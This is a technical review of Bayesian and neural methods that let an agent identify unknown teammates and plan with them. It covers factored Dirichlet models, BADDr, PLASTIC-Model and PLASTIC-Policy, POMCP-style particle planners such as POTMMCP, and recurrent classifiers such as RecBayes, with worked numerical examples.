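
Factoring is a form of parameter tying. In the line of computers, it assumes that a computer behaves identically in all 128 states that agree on its own condition and that of its two neighbours. The counts remain exact Dirichlet counts, and each observed step adds one example for every computer. The expert has to know which variables affect each computer, but not how.

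### When the agent doesn't know the graph

Ross and Pineau's operator doesn't know which computers are connected. Ten computers have 45 possible connections, which gives 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) possible graphs, too many to compute an exact posterior. Ross and Pineau instead keep a sample of eight or ten graphs, each with its own exact counts, and multiply each graph's probability by the probability of the latest change of state under that graph. This is again Bayes' rule over a library of models, except that each model's counts are also updated with new data.

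A small random sample probably won't contain a good graph. When the sample predicts the data badly enough, the agent draws new graphs by repeatedly adding or removing a connection, and it tends to keep a change if the resulting graph fits the whole record better. It then recalculates the counts for each new graph from the record.

When the computers were connected in a line, the operator reached the best possible return within about 200 steps, as quickly as one that was given the connections from the start. An operator whose model let every computer depend on all the others took far longer, and when the computers were connected in a tree, it had not improved after 1,500 steps.

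The result for the dense network is more surprising, because the operator that had to learn the graph predicted the computers' behaviour sooner than the one that knew the true graph, even though its own graphs were still far from correct. The true graph has at least 64 rows per computer, and a simpler one can make reasonable predictions from much less data. An ad hoc agent with only a few minutes to get to know its team may therefore do better with a model that is too simple than with a correct one. Ross and Pineau did help the learning operator by telling it that connections work in both directions and what rebooting does, and by letting it see the whole state.

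Hidden states make the problem harder. Poupart and Vlassis showed that the posterior of a factored POMDP is a mixture of products of Dirichlet distributions and keeps this form after every update, but tracking the mixture exactly soon becomes impractical. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs* (Katt, Oliehoek and Amato, 2018) approximates it with particles, each consisting of a possible current state, graph and set of counts.

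Their experiments show that a wrong graph can badly impair learning. They added seven irrelevant yes-or-no variables to the tiger problem, which gives 2⁸ = 256 states. The sound the agent hears depends only on where the tiger is, so the true observation model needs two rows. An agent with a full table had to learn all 256 rows and did not improve in 400 episodes.

An agent that learned the graph by discarding bad particles got worse over time on average. It did well in most runs, but occasionally all its surviving particles shared a graph in which the tiger's position had no effect on the sound. The agent then saw no value in listening and opened doors at random. The reward is −100 for finding the tiger and 10 for finding the gold, so opening a random door averages −45. The agent could not recover, because updating the counts can't add a missing arrow and no particle with the right graph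 was left.

To fix this, the agent generated new particles from the full history whenever the current ones predicted poorly. The procedure samples a sequence of hidden states given a graph and its counts, then samples a new graph and counts given that sequence. With this change, the agent learned the tiger problem reliably. In a second problem, where a plane must avoid a moving obstacle, it outperformed an agent that knew the graph but did not refresh its particles, because new particles improve the counts as well as the graph.

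### Neural networks inside the graph

Factoring saves little when a variable has many parents. A predator's move might depend on the positions of all four predators and the prey, and its table would then have one row for every state. *Neural Bayesian Networks for Modular and Scalable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Briglia and Mariani, 2026) keeps the graph but allows a neural network to replace any table, taking the parents' values and outputting a probability distribution. Such a network need not grow exponentially with the number of parents, and it can handle continuous variables, which a table would have to divide into bins.

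On artificial problems whose variables followed complicated continuous distributions, the neural version had between a third and 60% of the error of the standard linear model. More data did not help the linear model. Its error per variable on unseen data (the average negative log-likelihood) was about 1.26 with 4,096 training examples and 1.27 with 65,536, while the neural version reached 1.20 with 4,096. However, the neural version trained much more slowly and exceeded the 20-minute limit at 500 variables. On discrete problems, where tables are a correct model, the tables in the new software matched those in existing packages.

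Briglia and Mariani assume that an expert supplies the graph and that the training data include every variable. They estimate a single best set of weights for each neural network, so there is no posterior over the weights, although the method is called Bayesian. An agent therefore can't tell a well-supported prediction from a guess about an unfamiliar combination of parent values. Briglia and Mariani have not yet tested the method on agents that make decisions.

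### Dropout as an approximate posterior

Keeping a posterior over a neural network's weights is difficult because each weight affects many predictions nonlinearly. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025) explains that the integrals in Bayes' rule have no analytical solution when there is a network between the unknown parameters and the data. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes recent methods that approximate a posterior directly over the environment's dynamics instead of the weights.

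In a Bayes-adaptive POMDP, each particle pairs a guessed state with a set of counts. Katt, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) point out in *BADDr* that any set of parameters could replace the counts, as long as there is a rule for updating them after each step. Planning with the updated parameters is optimal for the agent's prior if they always give the same predictions as the full history would. Dirichlet counts meet this condition.

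BADDr replaces the counts with two neural networks, one that predicts the next state and one that predicts the observation. It approximates the posterior with dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's nodes each time the network runs. Each selection gives a slightly different prediction, and BADDr uses the spread of these predictions to measure uncertainty. After each real step, it updates the networks in each particle with one step of gradient descent, a small adjustment of the weights that makes the latest transition more probable. This adjustment also changes predictions in other states, which allows BADDr to generalise.

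This update doesn't meet the condition exactly. In a minimal network, a single weight x gives a teammate's step east the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). With a learning rate of 1, a step east raises x by 1 − p and any other move lowers it by p. Starting from x = 0, a step east followed by another move leaves p at 0.47, while the same two moves in reverse order leave it at 0.53. Counts would give 0.5 either way. The experiments used learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.005, so the order matters much less there. But with a fixed learning rate, the thousandth observation can change the prediction as much as the first, whereas predictions based on counts change less as evidence accumulates.

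The agent needs a way to sample simulators of environments it might face, and it trains a network on each one before it starts, so an expert doesn't have to write down the prior. The agent must also know the reward function and the possible states.

### How BADDr performed

Katt and colleagues did not expect BADDr to beat tables on small problems, which tables represent compactly, and it mostly matched them. In the tiger problem, BADDr needed about twice as much data as the tabular agent to reach the same performance. In one run they examined closely, BADDr's estimate of how often the agent hears the tiger correctly converged on the true value of 0.85 within 20 episodes. BADDr and the tabular agent performed the same in a driving game where the agent overtakes cars in three lanes without knowing which lane is fastest.

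BADDr did slightly worse than a factored count-based agent at steering the plane around the obstacle. The count-based agent started with large counts for its sensors and small ones for the obstacle, so its prior was confident about the sensors and easy to revise about the obstacle. Katt and colleagues suspected that dropout networks can't easily express this mixture of confidence and doubt. When they made the count-based agent's prior as uncertain as BADDr's, the agent did worse than BADDr, which supports their explanation. The count-based agent also had the correct graph, which an expert may not know.

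With nine lanes, the driving game has about 90 million states, and the factored model ran out of memory. The agent sees only the car in its own lane, so its observation depends on its lane and potentially on the position of any of the nine cars. The graph therefore does not shrink the observation table. BADDr learned this version in about as many episodes as the three-lane one and performed nearly as well as a planner that had the true model. It also came close to the true model's performance on grids of up to 32 by 32 cells, but there it started with models of its sensors and of turning, and had to learn only how far a step forward would move it.

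Katt and colleagues also switched off the gradient steps, so the agent could only reweight its initial networks. In the tiger problem, it then needed 128 networks to do about as well as BADDr did with 8. A small library of fixed models may therefore perform poorly if the true model is missing. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses Dirichlet counts for discrete problems but reweights an ensemble of neural networks in this way for continuous ones. The tiger problem is too different from these to show how large that ensemble would have to be.

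BADDr needed 40 to 1,200 times fewer episodes than DPFRL, a deep-learning method that starts without a prior, to reach the same return. In the tiger problem, BADDr needed 400 episodes and DPFRL needed 20,000. These figures include only episodes in the real task, not the simulated data that BADDr's networks learned from beforehand. The results show how much a good prior helps, but Katt and colleagues did not test how BADDr performs when its simulators are badly wrong.

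### Learning only the teammate

None of BADDr's test problems had a teammate. *On-Robot Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (Nguyen, Katt and colleagues, 2023) adapts BADDr for robots that work with people by combining dropout networks with a factored model. It splits the state into a robot part and a human part. A fixed, existing physics simulator predicts the robot part, while dropout networks learn the person's behaviour. The posterior splits the same way, so the agent can update its model of the person without changing its model of the robot. In two tasks with real people, the robot performed almost optimally after a handful of episodes.

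This suits ad hoc teamwork better than learning everything in one network, because a robot that meets a new teammate doesn't have to relearn how its own arm moves. However, it relies on an accurate simulator. The agent gives the simulator a probability of 1, which no observation can lower under Bayes' rule, so the networks for the person's behaviour would probably have to compensate for the simulator's mistakes.

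## Learned teammate models and planning by simulation

Barrett and colleagues' agent, PLASTIC, identified its teammates in a pursuit game with about 10¹³ states, ten million times as many as in the largest *RecBayes* grid. It avoided tables by describing each state with a few features and planning only for situations it might soon reach. The agent has two versions. PLASTIC-Model learns to predict each past team's moves and uses those predictions to plan its own moves during play. PLASTIC-Policy learns beforehand how to play alongside each past team, so during play it only has to identify its current team.

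### A decision tree for each past team

A decision tree applies a series of tests to a state and ends in a leaf, which holds a probability for each move. A tree for the greedy predator might test whether the prey is more than one cell to the east, then whether another predator stands in the way, and end in a leaf that gives "east" a probability of 0.9. All states with the same test results share that leaf. This is a kind of parameter tying in which the learning algorithm, rather than an expert, chooses the tied states from the data.

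PLASTIC-Model's trees can ask about 16 features:

- the positions of the prey and the other three predators, relative to the predator whose move the tree predicts,
- whether that predator is next to the prey, and which of the four cells around the prey are occupied,
- the predator's number on its team, because some teams give their members different jobs,
- its last two moves, which are a rough guide to where it is heading.

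A tree with 1,000 leaves would have, on average, 200 of the 200,000 recorded moves in each leaf. With the add-one rule, the expected error in a leaf would be below 0.02 if the predator behaved the same way in all the states that share it. If the predator's behaviour differs between those states, the tree is wrong in some of them, but the algorithm can split the leaf when it has more data. Barrett and colleagues also tried several other methods, including nearest neighbours and support vector machines, and chose trees for their combination of accuracy and training speed.

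During play, the agent runs the current state through every tree, gets the probability each tree assigned to the move each teammate made, and reweights the trees with the polynomial-weights rule.

### Planning with sampled futures

The agent also needs a good response to the team it has identified. Value iteration, an exact method that recalculates every state's value, took 12 hours on a five-by-five grid, where four predators and a prey have about 6.4 million possible arrangements. At the same speed per state, it would take more than 2,000 years on the 20-by-20 grid.

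PLASTIC-Model instead uses UCT (Upper Confidence bounds for Trees), which Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced in 2006. Before each move, the agent simulates many possible continuations from the present state. Each simulation works as follows:

1. The agent draws one past team from its library, with a probability equal to that team's current weight.
2. It chooses a move for itself, samples the teammates' moves from that team's decision tree, moves the prey at random and applies the rules of the grid. It repeats this for the following turns.
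3. It adds the resulting reward to a running average for each move it made along the way.

The simulations build up a search tree of the situations they have passed through. In each of these, the agent tries the move with the highest value of

average reward + c √(log N / n),

where N is the number of simulations that have reached the situation, n is the number that tried this move there, and c is a constant. Suppose 100 simulations have reached a situation. North has an average reward of 0.6 after 80 tries and south has 0.5 after 20. With c = √2, the scores are 0.94 for north and 1.18 for south, so the next simulation goes south, because the estimate for south is less certain. When a simulation reaches a situation outside the search tree, the agent adds it to the tree and plays on with simple moves, often random ones, to get a rough estimate of its value.

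The computing time depends on the number and length of the simulations. Whether the grid has 10¹³ states or 10³⁰, the agent works only with the states its simulations visit.

The agent draws a team once per simulation because switching teams partway through could lead to states that no team in the library would produce. It pools results for all teams in one search tree. Barrett and colleagues say that separate estimates for each team would be better in principle but would need many more simulations.

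The table shows how many times the predators caught the prey in 500 steps when the agent knew which team it had joined. In the last column, the agent copied its teammates' behaviour.

| Grid and teammates | Value iteration | UCT | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5, greedy | 92.8 | 91.7 | 67.8 |
| 5 × 5, teammate-aware | 81.0 | 80.5 | 63.9 |
| 20 × 20, greedy with random detours | too slow | 15.1 | 6.1 |
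| 20 × 20, random destinations near the prey | too slow | 14.5 | 2.6 |

On the small grid, UCT performed about 1% worse than exact planning and took less than 10 seconds per episode. Value iteration has to run only once, but UCT would use as much computing time only after at least 4,300 episodes. The large grid has no exact result for comparison, but planning far outperformed copying.

UCT provably finds the best move given enough simulations, but in the worst case it can need exponentially many. Wrong teammate models are a more serious problem, because they can make the resulting plan arbitrarily bad, whether it comes from UCT or value iteration.

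### Teams the agent had never met

When the agent knew only that its teammates were one of four hand-written types, it did nearly as well as when it knew which type they were. On the 20-by-20 grid, the difference was statistically significant for two of the four types. Two of the types choose their moves partly at random, and their likely moves overlap, so they are harder to tell apart.

The harder test used teams written by students at Bar-Ilan University for an assignment that never mentioned ad hoc teamwork. Barrett and colleagues used 29 of the class's 31 teams, excluding one that never caught the prey and another that was too slow. With only the four hand-written types in its library, the agent caught the prey 13.4 times in 500 steps, compared with 10.0 for the student predator it replaced.

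That result is surprisingly good for a library that fitted the students' teams badly. Barrett and colleagues measure how well an agent predicts its teammates on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than giving every move the same probability. The four hand-written types scored 0.10 on the student teams. Many of the student predators were probably poor hunters, so the agent may have needed only a rough idea of their intentions to hunt better than they did. The measure also weights all states equally, however often they come up in a hunt.

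Decision trees learned from the other 28 student teams scored 0.28. With these trees, the agent again did better than the predator it replaced, but worse than an agent whose library also included the current team. Both agents did worse than one that knew the team's actual program. All these differences were statistically significant.

Students on the same course might write similar teams, so Barrett and colleagues also tested the 29 trees with 12 teams from the previous year's class. The agent still far outperformed the predator it replaced. This is good evidence that the trees generalise, but both classes had the same kind of assignment in the same workshop. The method depends on the teams being similar, and nobody checked in advance whether they were.

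An agent that can briefly watch a new team before joining it can adapt its old data to that team. A procedure called TwoStageTransfer tests how useful each past team's records are for predicting the new team's moves, weights them accordingly and trains one more tree on the combined data. Adding this tree to the library after 100 steps of watching led to significantly more catches. Watching for ten steps worked about as well as watching for 100, and 1,000 steps worked better.

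### One policy per team in simulated soccer

Planning by simulation needs a fast, accurate simulator, which is hard to provide for a game such as soccer. *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains* (Barrett and Stone, 2015) introduces PLASTIC-Policy for this case and tests it in half field offense, a part of the RoboCup 2D simulation in which attackers try to score against defenders within 50 seconds. Positions and speeds are continuous, so the number of states is effectively infinite. The agent played with one teammate against two defenders, or with three teammates against five. Its teammates came from seven programs, six of them among the top eight in the 2013 RoboCup competition.

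The agent first played 100,000 episodes with each team and tried different actions, such as passing, dribbling or moving towards the nearest opponent. It stored each experience as the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. The reward was 1,000 for a goal, −1,000 for a failed attack and −1 for every time step.

It then used fitted Q-iteration to turn these experiences into a policy. The algorithm starts with an estimate of zero for the long-run reward Q of every action. It goes through the stored experiences repeatedly and adjusts each estimate towards

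r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

After one pass, the estimates reflect only immediate rewards. If shots from a certain position scored 60% of the time, shooting from there has a value of about 0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 1,000 = 200. On the next pass, an action that led to that position gets a value slightly below 200, and later passes extend this to earlier actions in the attack.

A table can't hold Q for continuous states, so the agent describes each state with a few features, eight in the two-player version. These include its position, the open angle to the goal and the distance to the nearest opponent. Tile coding covers the feature values with overlapping grids of tiles. Each state activates a few tiles, and Q is the sum of their weights. Similar states share many tiles, so what the agent learns in one state also changes its estimates for similar ones.

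The resulting policies specify what the agent should do but don't predict what its teammates will do, so the agent identifies teams from the stored experiences. After each action, it searches each past team's records for the state most similar to the one it was just in. It then compares what happened next in the record with what happened next in the current game. It assumes the differences follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 4 for distances and 40 degrees for angles, and multiplies the probabilities of the individual differences.

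If a teammate ends up 2 units from where one team's record suggests and 8 units from where another's does, the probabilities relative to a perfect match are 0.88 and 0.14. Bayes' rule would shift the odds by a factor of 6.5 in favour of the first team. The agent instead uses polynomial weights with η = 0.1, which shift the odds by only 8%, so it would take about nine such observations to double them. This caution makes sense because the nearest recorded state may be a poor match. The agent then follows the policy for the most probable team rather than mixing policies.

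Identification was slow but good enough. In the two-player version, the correct team was the most probable after five episodes in 90% of trials, although its probability took more than 15 episodes to exceed 0.9. The table shows how often some simpler approaches scored.

| Approach | 2 against 2 | 4 against 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The team plays without the agent | 19.0% | 29.0% |
| One policy learned from all seven teams' data | 38.2% | 35.0% |
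| Choosing among the seven policies by trial and error, after 100 episodes | 37.7% | 34.1% |
| The same after 10,000 episodes (2 against 2) or 20,000 (4 against 5) | 41.8% | 35.7% |

Within 25 episodes, PLASTIC-Policy scored about as often as an agent that knew its team from the start. In the larger game, it was significantly better than the single combined policy from the third episode. It learned much faster than trial and error because every action gave it evidence, whereas trial and error learns only from whether each attack ends in a goal or a miss. The gains over the combined policy were modest, though. In the larger game, identifying the team added at most three goals per 100 attacks, and every strategy with the agent on the field scored between 30% and 38% of the time.

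Barrett and colleagues describe the seven soccer teams as previously unknown, but the agent had already learned a policy for each of them. The experiment therefore tested only whether the agent could recognise a familiar team. It also gave the agent exact positions, without the sensor noise of the RoboCup game. Sousa later tried recurrent networks in the same soccer task with parts of the state hidden (*Ad Hoc Teamwork using Approximate Representations*, 2022).

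Policies are also harder to reuse than models of individual teammates. Seven types of player can form 84 different groups of three, and PLASTIC-Policy would need a policy for each group, while PLASTIC-Model would need only seven models, which it could combine while planning.

### Learning the environment only once

PLASTIC-Model needs an exact, hand-written model of the environment. PLASTIC-Policy has no such model, so it must relearn the game with every new team, even though the ball and the pitch behave the same way for every team.

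Ribeiro's TEAMSTER (2023) learns one model of how the environment responds to all agents' actions, which it reuses across teams, and a separate model of each team's behaviour. When it meets a new team, it needs only a new team model, which it can keep improving during play. In tests on four domains, TEAMSTER was more flexible than PLASTIC-Model and adapted to new teams more efficiently than PLASTIC-Policy.

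These methods all rely on someone choosing features or likelihoods that suit the task. *ReCoLLAB* (2025), which applies language models to recognising teammates, cautions that such designs may be brittle when the agent sees only part of the state. For example, a tree that branches on the prey's position can't be evaluated when the prey is out of sight.

### Particles in place of a belief state

An exact belief state over 10¹³ states would need 80 TB. POMCP, which Silver and Veness introduced in 2010, replaces it with a set of sampled states, or particles. If the prey is behind a wall in 300 of 1,000 particles, the agent assigns a probability of 0.3 to the prey being there.

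POMCP plans much like UCT. Each simulation starts from a randomly chosen particle, and a simulator supplies the next state, observation and reward, so the agent doesn't need a transition table. The search tree branches on the agent's own actions and observations, because the agent must choose its actions from these alone. After the agent acts and receives a real observation, it keeps the particles whose simulated observation matches the real one. This is an approximate Bayesian update, since particles in a state that makes the observation twice as probable are twice as likely to be kept.

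BA-POMCP, which Katt, Oliehoek and Amato developed for the Bayes-adaptive POMDP, extends this method to environments with unknown probabilities by adding a set of counts to each particle. The simulations can then account for what the agent might learn about the environment, but BA-POMCP has no separate model of a teammate to identify.

### Particles that contain a teammate

Schwartz, Kurniawati and Hutter (2023), in *Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning*, apply the same idea to an unknown partner that also sees only part of the state. In their planner, POTMMCP, a particle has three parts:

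- a guess at the current state,
- a guess at the partner's policy, drawn from a known set,
- a guess at everything the partner has done and observed so far.

Each particle in POTMMCP includes a guess at the partner's history, because the partner's policy depends on what the partner has seen and the agent can't observe that. To move a particle forward, POTMMCP runs the guessed policy on the guessed history to get the partner's move. It then passes both agents' moves to the simulator and adds the partner's simulated observation to the history.

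The agent can therefore use the particles to identify its partner without seeing any of the partner's actions. In the hunt where a predator stands just outside the agent's window, the predator would come into view by stepping east, which it does with probability 0.8 if the team is greedy and 0.2 if it is teammate-aware. The agent has 500 particles for each team. If the predator appears, about 400 greedy particles and 100 teammate-aware ones match the observation. The greedy team's share is then about 0.8, the same as under exact Bayesian updating.

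POTMMCP's simulations also account for the value of gathering information. Later moves in the search tree can depend on what earlier moves revealed, so the search assigns a higher value to moves that show which team the agent has joined. Schwartz and colleagues prove that with unlimited simulations POTMMCP finds the best possible policy for the agent's prior over partner policies.

In practice, the agent can run only a few simulations, so it has to choose them well. POTMMCP does this with a meta-policy, which suggests how to play against each type of partner. To build it, the agent pairs every policy in its set with every other for 1,000 episodes and records each pair's average reward U. Against a given partner, the meta-policy picks each policy with a probability proportional to exp(U/τ). If two policies earn 0.8 and 0.3 with a certain partner and τ = 0.25, their probabilities are 0.88 and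 0.12. In each simulation, POTMMCP favours moves that the meta-policy is more likely to choose, but it still tries the others. At the edge of the search tree, it estimates future reward with the chosen policy's neural network instead of a random playout.

### How well POTMMCP worked

The tests covered three kinds of task. In the driving task, vehicles must reach their destinations without crashing. In pursuit-evasion, one agent tries to reach a safe place without the other seeing it. In predator-prey, two or four predators with five-by-five observation windows hunt three prey that run away.

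| Environment | States | Possible observations |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 2.7 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁶ |
| Pursuit-evasion | 2.3 × 10⁷ | 64 |
| Predator-prey, two predators | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 7 × 10⁶ |
| Predator-prey, four predators | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁰ |

The sizes in the table are estimates. Schwartz and colleagues also give a figure of about 10⁸ observations for the largest environment, several hundred times smaller than the one in the table. The planner never lists the observations, so the difference has little bearing on the result.

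Each environment had four or five partner policies, all neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Given the same planning time, from 0.1 to 20 seconds per move, POTMMCP earned more reward than the earlier planner, I-POMCP-PF, in every environment. In two environments it matched an agent that knew the partner's policy and used the best available response to it. With 20 seconds per move, it searched about 13 steps ahead, compared with about 5 for I-POMCP-PF. The deeper search helped most in pursuit-evasion, where the evader has to choose its route early.

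I-POMCP-PF had been tested only with a partner of known type, so Schwartz and colleagues extended it to handle several types before comparing it with POTMMCP. They also removed its model of communication. They gave one version the meta-policy's reward estimates, but it did no better than the version with random playouts, and sometimes worse. Better reward estimates therefore don't explain POTMMCP's advantage, which seems to come from using the meta-policy to choose which moves to explore.

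POTMMCP also did well with 15 partner policies in driving and pursuit-evasion. Each simulation uses only one policy, so a larger set doesn't slow simulations down, though POTMMCP may need more particles to represent all the policies.

Its predecessor, BAPOSGMCP, gives a better idea of how much identifying partners contributes. In *Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning for Type-Based Reasoning in Large Partially Observable Environments*, Schwartz and Kurniawati tested a version that updates its particles and follows the meta-policy for the likely partners, but does no search. In predator-prey, where the agent has to fit in with a trained team, this version did much better than choosing a policy at the start and keeping it. In the other environments it did no better or even worse, and the gains came from search. Identifying the team therefore seems to matter most when teams have incompatible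 habits. ATPO's results fit this pattern, since its posterior helped only in domains where a wrong best response greatly reduced performance.

The posterior never became certain in any of BAPOSGMCP's environments. In a foraging game with hand-written partners, the agent didn't learn the partner's type at all, but it still predicted the partner's moves fairly well, probably because the types behaved so similarly.

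### How particles run out

With exact updating, an unlikely team keeps a small posterior probability and can recover, but a team with no particles left has probability zero. Suppose the agent in the hunt refills its collection to 1,000 particles after every step, and the predator makes five moves in a row that are four times as likely under the greedy team. The exact posterior of the teammate-aware team is then about 1 in 1,000, so on average one teammate-aware particle is left, and there is at least a one-in-three chance that none are. If the team is teammate-aware and made some unusual moves, an agent with no such particles can no longer discover this, because it makes new particles by moving old ones forward.

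The agent can also lose almost all its particles at once after a surprising observation. Both planners then use rejection sampling to replace them. They draw an old particle, simulate the last step again, and keep the result only if it matches the real observation. If one simulated step in 10,000 matches, each new particle takes about 10,000 attempts.

Schwartz and Kurniawati limited BAPOSGMCP to 1,000 rejected samples per belief update to save time. Once it reached the limit, it accepted particles without checking them against the observation, which made the belief less accurate. It reached the limit more often with 1,000 simulations per move than with fewer, because it needed more new particles. As a result, its beliefs were less accurate with more computation in some environments.

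POTMMCP used 100 particles per second of planning time. With 0.1 seconds per move, it had about 10 particles to represent the state, the partner's policy and the partner's history. With 20 seconds, it had about 2,000 and its beliefs were generally more accurate, but a 50-step episode would take about 17 minutes. A robot working beside a person would have far less time per move.

### What these methods need to know

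Each of these methods avoids the tables at the price of some other requirement.

| Method | What the agent observes during play | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| PLASTIC-Model | Full state and teammates' actions | Exact rules of the environment, records of each past team |
| PLASTIC-Policy | Full state | Many episodes of play with each past team |
| POTMMCP | Its own observations | A simulator, and partner policies it can run |
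| ATPO | Its own observations | Complete probability tables for each team-task |
| RecBayes | Its own observations | Neural networks trained for each team-task |

ATPO's tables contain more information than a simulator, because they list every probability, whereas a simulator only draws samples. But ATPO needs only the combined effect of the environment and the team. POTMMCP needs the two separately, and must be able to run the partner's policy on any history the partner might have had. RecBayes doesn't need any simulation during play.

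POTMMCP also works best when its set includes policies close to its partner's. Schwartz and colleagues tested it with new partners trained the same way as the known ones but with different random seeds. It still did better than I-POMCP-PF, but it got significantly less reward than with the known partners. People are likely to differ from the trained policies much more than these new partners did. Adding a person's behaviour to the set would require a policy learned from recordings of both what the person did and what they could see at each step.

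## Recurrent classifiers that identify the team from observations

An agent can record its observations and actions while practising with a team, even if it never sees the full state or its teammates' actions. If each recording is labelled with the team's identity, a neural network can learn to identify the team from the recording. This requires no simulator or runnable copy of the teammates' policies, but the network needs memory because a single observation rarely identifies the team.

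### POPP, a policy with memory

Sousa's POPP (Partially Observable PLASTIC-Policy) plays half field offense with parts of the pitch hidden. Like PLASTIC-Policy, it learns one policy for each past teammate, but it estimates the value of each action with a recurrent network. The network has 25 input features, one layer of 12 memory units and an output for each of five actions. POPP trained for 40,000 episodes with each of three teammates, which came from the RoboCup programs aut, base and helios.

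POPP uses memory only in its policies. It identifies a teammate as PLASTIC-Policy did, by finding the stored observation most similar to its previous one and comparing what happened next in each case. An observation with half the players missing can resemble many stored ones, and the agent does not use anything it saw earlier to choose between them.

With teammates drawn from the three known and three unknown programs, POPP scored in about 42% of episodes, while the original teams averaged 72%. It clearly beat a version without recurrence. The agent had learned to pass whenever it could. Sousa attributes this to ready-made actions, such as shooting, often failing when information is missing.

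After 25 episodes, POPP gave the right teammate a probability above one half when that teammate was aut or base. With helios, its probabilities stayed nearly uniform, with base slightly the highest. Sousa suggests that base behaves so unpredictably that its recordings cover a wide range of situations, and some of them match almost anything. POPP also scored slightly more often with the unknown teammates than with the known ones. Sousa interprets this as evidence that its experience transferred well, but it could equally mean that the three cautious policies were nearly interchangeable, so identifying the teammate made little difference.

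### How RecBayes trains and plays

RecBayes gives the identifier a memory too. Ribeiro and colleagues build the agent in two stages before it meets its team:

1. The agent practises with each known team-task for the same number of episodes. It records its actions, observations and rewards, and uses them to train a policy for that team-task.
2. It pools the recordings, labels each with its team-task, and trains one recurrent classifier to predict the label.

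Ribeiro and colleagues trained the policies in two ways. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) updates the policy in small steps, raising the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. DreamerV3 first learns a model that predicts what the agent will observe, then trains the policy on episodes simulated with that model. Both produce approximate best responses, since neither is guaranteed to find the best policy.

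During play, the agent feeds each new action and observation to the classifier and to all the policies, which have memories of their own. It then draws its next action from

π(a | h) = Σ p̂(k | h) πₖ(a | h),

where p̂(k | h) is the classifier's output for team-task k after history h. This is ATPO's mixture with a learned posterior in place of the calculated one. RecBayes never calculates a likelihood or a belief state, and its classifier outputs a complete new set of probabilities at every step.

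### The network and the tables it replaces

The classifier receives the 125 numbers that encode the agent's five-by-five window. Convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the window, compress them into 64 numbers. These go into a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which updates each number m in its memory by the rule

new m = (1 − u) × old m + u × candidate.

The unit calculates the candidate and the gate u, which lies between 0 and 1, from the current input and the old memory. If u is close to 0, the old value changes little. A GRU could therefore retain the fact that a predator was heading west when it left the window. Two further layers turn the memory into 128 numbers, from which the classifier calculates a probability for each team-task.

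The sizes 64 and 128 allow a rough estimate of the number of parameters. The estimate below assumes two layers of three-by-three filters, 32 in the first and 64 in the second, which would reduce the window to 64 numbers. It also assumes a memory of 128 numbers, hidden layers of 128, five possible actions and seven team-tasks.

| Part of the network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | 20,000 |
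| Gated recurrent unit | 76,000 |
| Two hidden layers | 33,000 |
| Output for seven team-tasks | 900 |
| Total | 130,000 |

Sparse transition tables for seven team-tasks on the ten-by-ten grid would have up to 850 million entries, about 6,500 times the number of parameters in the classifier. The agent also needs a policy for each team-task, and if each PPO policy is about as large as the classifier, the whole agent has around a million parameters. One classifier update takes roughly 140,000 multiplications, compared with 170 million for an exact update with sparse tables.

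The classifier has the same number of parameters on both grid sizes because the window is the same. It may still need different amounts of training on each, and Ribeiro and colleagues don't report how many episodes it took.

The classifier also stores far less information. Exact updating stores a belief state for each team-task, which comes to 6.8 million numbers on the ten-by-ten grid, while the GRU in this estimate stores 128. The GRU can discard most of the information because the classifier only has to distinguish the team-tasks, which doesn't require tracking where everything is. The tables could also be used to answer questions that the classifier can't, such as where a teammate will go next.

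### Why the classifier's output is a posterior

A classifier trained in the usual way minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one recording is

−log p̂(k | h),

where k is the correct team-task. The loss is zero if the classifier gives the correct team-task a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

Several team-tasks can produce the same history, so no classifier can always be right. Let qₖ be the share of recordings with history h that come from team-task k. The average loss over those recordings is

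−Σ qₖ log p̂ₖ = −Σ qₖ log qₖ + Σ qₖ log(qₖ / p̂ₖ).

The classifier does not affect the first sum on the right. The second is the KL divergence between the true shares and the classifier's output, which is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when p̂ₖ = qₖ for every team-task.

Suppose the agent has 1,000 recordings of the hunt from the greedy team and 1,000 from the teammate-aware team. The nearer western predator steps east in 800 of the greedy team's recordings and 200 of the teammate-aware team's. Among these 1,000 recordings with a step east, a classifier that gives the greedy team a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. The loss is 0.50 with a probability of 0.8 and 0.64 with 0.95. It is lowest at 0.8, the posterior from Bayes' rule.

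The connection to Bayes' rule holds in general. If the agent has Nₖ recordings of team-task k, the expected share of team-task k among those with history h is

qₖ = Nₖ P(h | k) / Σ Nⱼ P(h | j),

which is Bayes' rule with the number of recordings as the prior. RecBayes practises equally long with every team-task, so its prior is uniform. With 3,000 greedy recordings and 1,000 teammate-aware ones, the same step east would give the greedy team a probability of 0.92 instead of 0.8.

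An agent that expects a different mix of teams can correct the prior without retraining. It multiplies each output by the ratio of the new prior to the old one, then rescales the results to sum to one. If teammate-aware teams are nine times as common as greedy ones, an output of 0.8 for the greedy team becomes 0.31.

The argument holds only if the network is flexible enough to represent the posterior, training finds the minimum, and there is plenty of data. It also covers only histories that occur in training. For other histories, the output depends on how the network generalises.

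The agent uses the classifier after every step, so it must also learn from unfinished episodes. The pseudocode in the RecBayes paper computes one output per recording. If that were the output at the end of the episode, training would do little to make the probabilities accurate after, for example, three steps. Summing the loss over every step of each recording solves this, and most recurrent classifiers of this kind are trained that way.

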